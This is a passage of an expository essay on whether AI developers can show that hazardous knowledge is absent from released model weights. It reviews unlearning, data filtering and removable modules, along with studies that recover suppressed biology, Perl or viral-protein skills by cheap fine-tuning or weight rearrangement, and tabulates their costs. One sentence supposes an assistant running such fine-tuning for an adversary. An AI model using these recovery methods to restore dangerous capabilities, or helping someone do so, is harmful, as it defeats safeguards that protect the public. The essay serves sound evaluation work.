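Conversely, a discovery can matter a great deal to the theory without affecting any message encrypted today. In November 2026, Anthropic published a method by which a future quantum computer could attack two current encryption standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), concludes that if these standards were scaled up, their security would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. At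 the sizes in use, however, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the attacks already known. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) puts the figure at far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level.

The security parameter in Brimhall and colleagues' definition raises the same difficulty, because a trained model has no such parameter to increase. An auditor needs specific values for t and ε.

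### How bounds expire

Even a claim of absence that gives actual figures becomes less useful over time. If the computation available to an adversary doubles every two years, a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing the search becomes a certainty in 20 years. A better method can have the same effect immediately. The improvement in the HAWK attack was equivalent to 20 doublings, or 40 years at that rate.

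Historical ciphers show how suddenly this can happen when the main obstacle is labour. In 1809 Napoleon ordered a coded letter to one of his generals, describing the positions of his troops in two dozen lines of cipher. It remained unsolved for more than 200 years, until the AI engineer Carter Church broke it in six hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Church said he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

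How long a secret has lasted is a poor measure of how much work it takes to uncover. The letter went unread for two centuries, but deciphering it could have taken only weeks without digital tools, according to The Straits Times. Historians had more important things to do, so hardly anyone tried. An audit that describes its adversary as a novice with a free week also needs to name the novice's AI tools, because they determine how much the novice can do in that week. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to last for years because AI has less relevant data to go on. More computation can't always make up for missing data, so claims that rest on missing data may last longer.

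A claim can also turn out to have been wrong from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their December statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these weaknesses "have always existed". Similarly, the (t, ε) definition refers to the best possible adversary, including methods that nobody has found yet. If someone discovers an attack that works within the claimed budget, the target was never absent at that budget, and the auditor's evidence was too weak to show that the target was present. By contrast, a claim about a given budget remains true when adversaries gain more computation.

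Cryptographers can respond to both problems by replacing the system. The two companies are moving their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned, and the review group recommends designs that make such replacements easy. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that people reach only through its servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Martin notes that officials already worry about people collecting encrypted data now to read it a decade later, and someone could store a weight file for the same reason. For an open-weight model, the budget should therefore reflect the computation adversaries will be able to use at any time while the target remains dangerous.

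### A statement for an auditor

No developer can honestly promise that a useful model contains no information about a hazardous step. The following example, with invented figures, is the kind of statement that a developer could defend:

> The targets are 2,000 four-option questions about steps in hazardous laboratory procedures. The adversary has the full weights, all scientific literature published before 1 December 2026 and every open-weight model released before then. The budget is 10²¹ operations, including those that run the model, plus 10,000 documents for fine-tuning and 90 days' work by two biologists without a laboratory. The tolerance is 5 percentage points. Three outside teams tried prompting, fine-tuning and reading the model's internal activations. They answered 31% of the questions correctly with the best method that used this model and 30% with the best method that did not.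 The true difference between these two methods is below 4 points with 95% confidence, and it was no larger at a tenth or a hundredth of the budget. The developer therefore knows of no adversary within the budget who exceeds the tolerance, but cannot prove that none exists. This statement lapses on 1 December 2027, or as soon as anyone publishes a method that exceeds the tolerance.

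## What tests with limited budgets have measured

A single successful attack would have refuted the claim in that example, but the three teams' failure to find one shows only that the methods they tried failed within that budget. Every published estimate of the effort needed to recover a fact is therefore an upper limit, because a method no one has found yet might take less.

Attempts to recover information can fail for reasons unrelated to what the weights contain, such as the adversary trying too few variations. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had altered to make fine-tuning harder. After an unusually thorough search for settings, they got as much accuracy from fine-tuning it as from fine-tuning the original model.

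Developers usually release weights at a lower numerical precision than they use in training, and this rounding can also hide a recovery. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) partly restored a model's lost ability to write Perl programs, then tested it again at the lower precision. About 82% of the gain from the gentlest fine-tuning disappeared, while nearly all of the gain from stronger fine-tuning remained.

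A model may also be too damaged to recover anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes fine-tuning tests on eleven unlearned versions of a Llama model. Some regained little because their general behavior had collapsed, while a version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points on questions about hazardous biology and computer security. An auditor should therefore check that a model still works before counting a failed attack as evidence that the information is absent.

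Recovering information from a model proves that the model held it, but the recovery may not help an adversary. Proud and Fram trained two models with 8 billion weights to refuse geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and both refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers and asked the larger models whether each suggestion was right. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the altered models picked it 91% of the time, against 96% for the unaltered model, so the facts were still in the weights. But over all 159 questions, the altered models' picks were right 84% of the time and the small model's own majority answer was right 85% of the time, so an adversary who already had the small model would have gained no advantage.

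### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's 2024 experiment is the clearest test of whether unlearning removes facts or hides them. They used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and facts it had learned in its original training, including the years of twentieth-century events and the answers to a filtered set of hazardous-knowledge questions. They applied three kinds of unlearning: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they adjusted each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects.

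They then divided each set into five parts of 157 facts. The adversary fine-tuned the model on four parts, the training split, and tested it on the fifth, the held-out split. Unlearning had suppressed the facts in both splits. If it had only trained the model to withhold facts of this kind, fine-tuning on the training split might restore the held-out facts too. It did restore them, and the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the held-out accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

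The result depends on the two splits being independent. Suppose an adversary fine-tunes a model on the sentence that gives 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, then asks for the year. A correct answer shows only that the model can learn. The same problem arises if someone could infer the held-out facts from the training split. If the facts are independent, the training split contains no information about the held-out answers, so any success beyond guessing must come from the weights. In the earlier notation, the experiment tests I(T;W|Z), where T is a held-out fact and Z is the training split.

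Deeb and Roger checked this assumption with randomly generated birthdays. They took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and fine-tuned it on the training split. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

They also built a model that was certain to still hold the birthdays, because the layers that stored them were frozen during unlearning. It answered 35% of the questions about the suppressed birthdays correctly, and 83% after retraining on other people's birthdays. By Fano's inequality, 35% accuracy on four-option questions implies that the model holds at least 0.04 of the 2 bits in each answer, while 83% implies at least 1.07 bits. Since the other birthdays were no help by themselves, the extra information must already have been in the weights.

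Unlearning worked better on birthdays the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Blind guessing would score at least 25% on that scale, so these models did little better than chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is shallower and easier to reverse than knowledge from the original training. If so, experiments with invented facts, which are the easiest to interpret, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for the facts developers worry about.

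Even if retraining recovered none of the held-out facts, that would not prove they were gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on some would not recover the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same kind of test and compares models with equally low accuracy before the attack. Adding the paper's method consistently lowers the accuracy that retraining recovers. The method may remove more of the information, or it may hide it in a way that this attack doesn't reverse.

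Skills don't divide into independent facts, but retraining a model on very few examples can also test whether a skill remains. Proud and Fram produced five models that had lost much of their ability to write Perl while staying within set limits on damage to other skills. All five regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples. Eight examples are too few to teach a programming language, so most of the skill must have survived. In all their experiments, which used public models with up to 8 billion weights, no method durably removed a capability while leaving neighbouring skills intact.

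### Relearning and removable weights

Researchers usually test filtered models by fine-tuning them on the material that the filter removed. This measures how much training the model needs to learn the material, not how much of it the weights already held. The amount of training still matters to an auditor, because an adversary doesn't care which part of the knowledge was already there. But to find out whether unlearning left something behind, we need to compare that amount with what a model that never learned the material would need.

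In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared ways of removing biology, using models of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all the data. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology (a token is a word or part of one). A model that had never seen articles labelled as biology needed 85 million, and one that had also never seen those on medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 92 million. The unlearned model needed only about a seventh as much text, presumably because it still had much of its knowledge of biology.

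Shilov and colleagues' own method confines the unwanted knowledge to weights that the developer can later delete. They reserve a small part of each layer, and biology articles update only that part. Some of the other articles train the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, so that the network works without it. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the model trained with the stricter filter. Learning everything else took about 5% more compute with this method.

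The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize, unlabelled articles on the unwanted subject mostly update those weights too. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The resulting model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two token counts, about 0.7%, "leakage", which measures an equivalent amount of training text, not mutual information.

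*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several removable modules in one model, including ones for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A developer could give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. Models without a module resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models did. But the test allowed only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that a much larger budget would partly restore the missing knowledge even in filtered models.

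### Filtered language models

O'Brien and colleagues gave their adversary about 600 times as much text. They fine-tuned their filtered 6.9-billion-weight models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant to this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no hazardous material. A model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal activations that hazardous text produces, quickly regained its knowledge of biological threats. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught it that knowledge, so its weights must still have held it. The filtered models didn't improve.

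A multiple-choice score can overstate what a model knows, because some answers can be guessed from the way the options are written. On the original test of hazardous biology, someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, later tested the same models with much shorter fine-tuning runs. The unfiltered model reached 60% on held-out questions and the filtered one reached 45%. The researchers then changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its outputs the same, and after fine-tuning it reached 54%. With a similar change, the unfiltered model reached only 43%. Changing only the unfiltered model was therefore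 enough to reverse the ranking (43% against 45%), even though neither change affected what the models knew.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering itself may provide little or no resistance. Their figures don't quite establish this, since the faster version of the filtered model still trailed the ordinary unfiltered one by 6 points, and each average comes from only three runs. But they do show that the measured resistance depends partly on how the weights are arranged, which an adversary who has the weights can change.

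They also prove that zero mutual information doesn't guarantee slow recovery. In their simplest example, the input is either 1 or −1, the right answer equals the input, and the model multiplies the input by a single weight. The developer releases the model with that weight at zero, so it always outputs zero and reveals nothing about the answer. One step of fine-tuning on one example sets the weight to 1, and every answer is then correct. The zero-information definition protects against an adversary who has only the weights. If the adversary also has examples of the missing knowledge, they supply the information themselves, and protection then depends on how slowly the model learns from those examples.

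Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used finer filtering to try to remove medicine but keep biology. They trained a classifier to mark individual medical tokens, then replaced those tokens with a placeholder and kept the rest of each document. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other sciences and only a slight loss in biology. The filtered models could still use medical words when asked about health, but rarely correctly, and one called bone cysts a type of bacteria.

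With this filter, a model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Rathi and Radford call this a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Removing whole documents instead produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. The computation used to train their models varied only about 100-fold, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to come from extrapolating to models smaller than any they trained.

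The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine a model learns from text without the medical words. It doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to recover, because an adversary can supply those words. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned one to match the unfiltered baseline. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned one.

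### Filtered protein models

Protein models give the most direct evidence on cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, trained with and without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins let the filtered models match the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars. That cost excludes the work of finding suitable sequences, but most of the relevant ones are public. The paper describes cheaper attacks as plausible.

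The filtered models also learned something about viruses from other organisms. One test measured how well the models' predictions of a mutation's effect on a protein correlated with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for a model trained without any viral proteins. The filtered model therefore improved about 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. Its training data still included non-viral relatives of viral proteins, which may account for part of the gain.

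A stricter filter also removed those relatives. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered model only on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of 16 viral tests, the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this fine-tuning and stayed ahead, but an adversary with no viral data could still recover part of what the filter had kept out. This is also the closest measurement so far of the effect behind premise 3, since harmless proteins evidently carry information about how viral ones behave.

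### Recovery costs as budgets

Under the (t, ε) definition, an auditor must state whom a budget describes. The table lists this for four recoveries. The dollar figure for O'Brien and colleagues is an estimate from the protein study, and the figure for Shilov and colleagues comes from applying that study's prices to their token counts.

| Model | What the adversary needs | Computation | Who could not do it |
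|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, 8 billion weights (Proud and Fram) | Eight Perl examples, for half the lost skill | Negligible | Almost nobody who can fine-tune a model |
| Biology in removable weights, 254 million (Shilov and colleagues) | 92 million tokens of biology | About $1 | People without a collection of biology texts |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion weights (protein study) | Public viral sequences | $47–79 | People who cannot fine-tune a model |
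| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion weights (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens of specialist papers | About $50 per run | People who cannot assemble the papers |

The cost of computation stops almost nobody in these cases. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", because someone who can run a hundred steps can cheaply run thousands more. Cheaper chips will therefore change little at these sizes, since halving a bill of 80 dollars brings in few new adversaries.

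Data may be a more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers from WMDP, which they note is fairly harmless but cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, including the test questions. Collecting truly dangerous material could take even rarer expertise. They add that little is known about how the effort put into such a collection affects the result. The obstacle disappears for everyone once one person publishes the collection or the restored weights.

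A recovered score doesn't measure how much an adversary gains. An adversary who has collected thousands of specialist papers already has the facts in them, and a language model fine-tuned on those papers mainly makes those facts easier to use. The protein model adds more, because nobody can predict the effect of a mutation just by reading a list of sequences. Spending about 50 dollars can therefore give an adversary very different advantages, and few of these experiments compare the restored model with what the adversary could do without it.

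A stronger model can help the adversary in ways that fine-tuning tests don't cover. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the right research summary. Their filtered models did well when the prompt contained the summary. A search tool or a more capable assistant could find that summary, though the researchers note that a person who can search may not need the model. An assistant could also run the fine-tuning for someone who lacks the skill, which would remove the only obstacle in the protein row of the table.

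### Filtering and recovery at larger sizes

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and the protein researchers all found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, measuring the effect as the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size. In the protein models, both kinds improved with size, and the gap grew because the unfiltered models improved faster. A developer who trains a larger filtered model may therefore still release one that contains more information about viruses than its predecessor did. An auditor assessing what an adversary could do with a model needs to measure the filtered model's absolute performance as well as the gap.

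Recovery also takes more computation in larger models, at least among the protein models. For predicting viral sequences, it took less than half an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 150 million weights, between 4 and 5 at 650 million, and between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. From 650 million to 3 billion weights, the total rose between three- and sixfold, while the computation per token rose about fourfold. Most of that increase may therefore come from the extra computation per token rather than from a need for more data.

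Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover, whereas the protein researchers found that larger models needed a larger share of their training tokens. The two results are hard to compare because the protein researchers gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the share could therefore fall even if the amount of computation needed to recover rose.

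Restoring a protein model a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested would cost at most about $8,000 if the number of tokens needed stayed the same. That would deter some hobbyists, but it is far less than WMDP cost to make. The actual cost could be higher if larger models need more data, or lower if someone finds a better method.

The benefit of filtering might also reverse in large enough models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter missed, or from a few examples in the prompt. The largest filtered model in these studies has 6.9 billion weights, which is too small to show whether this happens.
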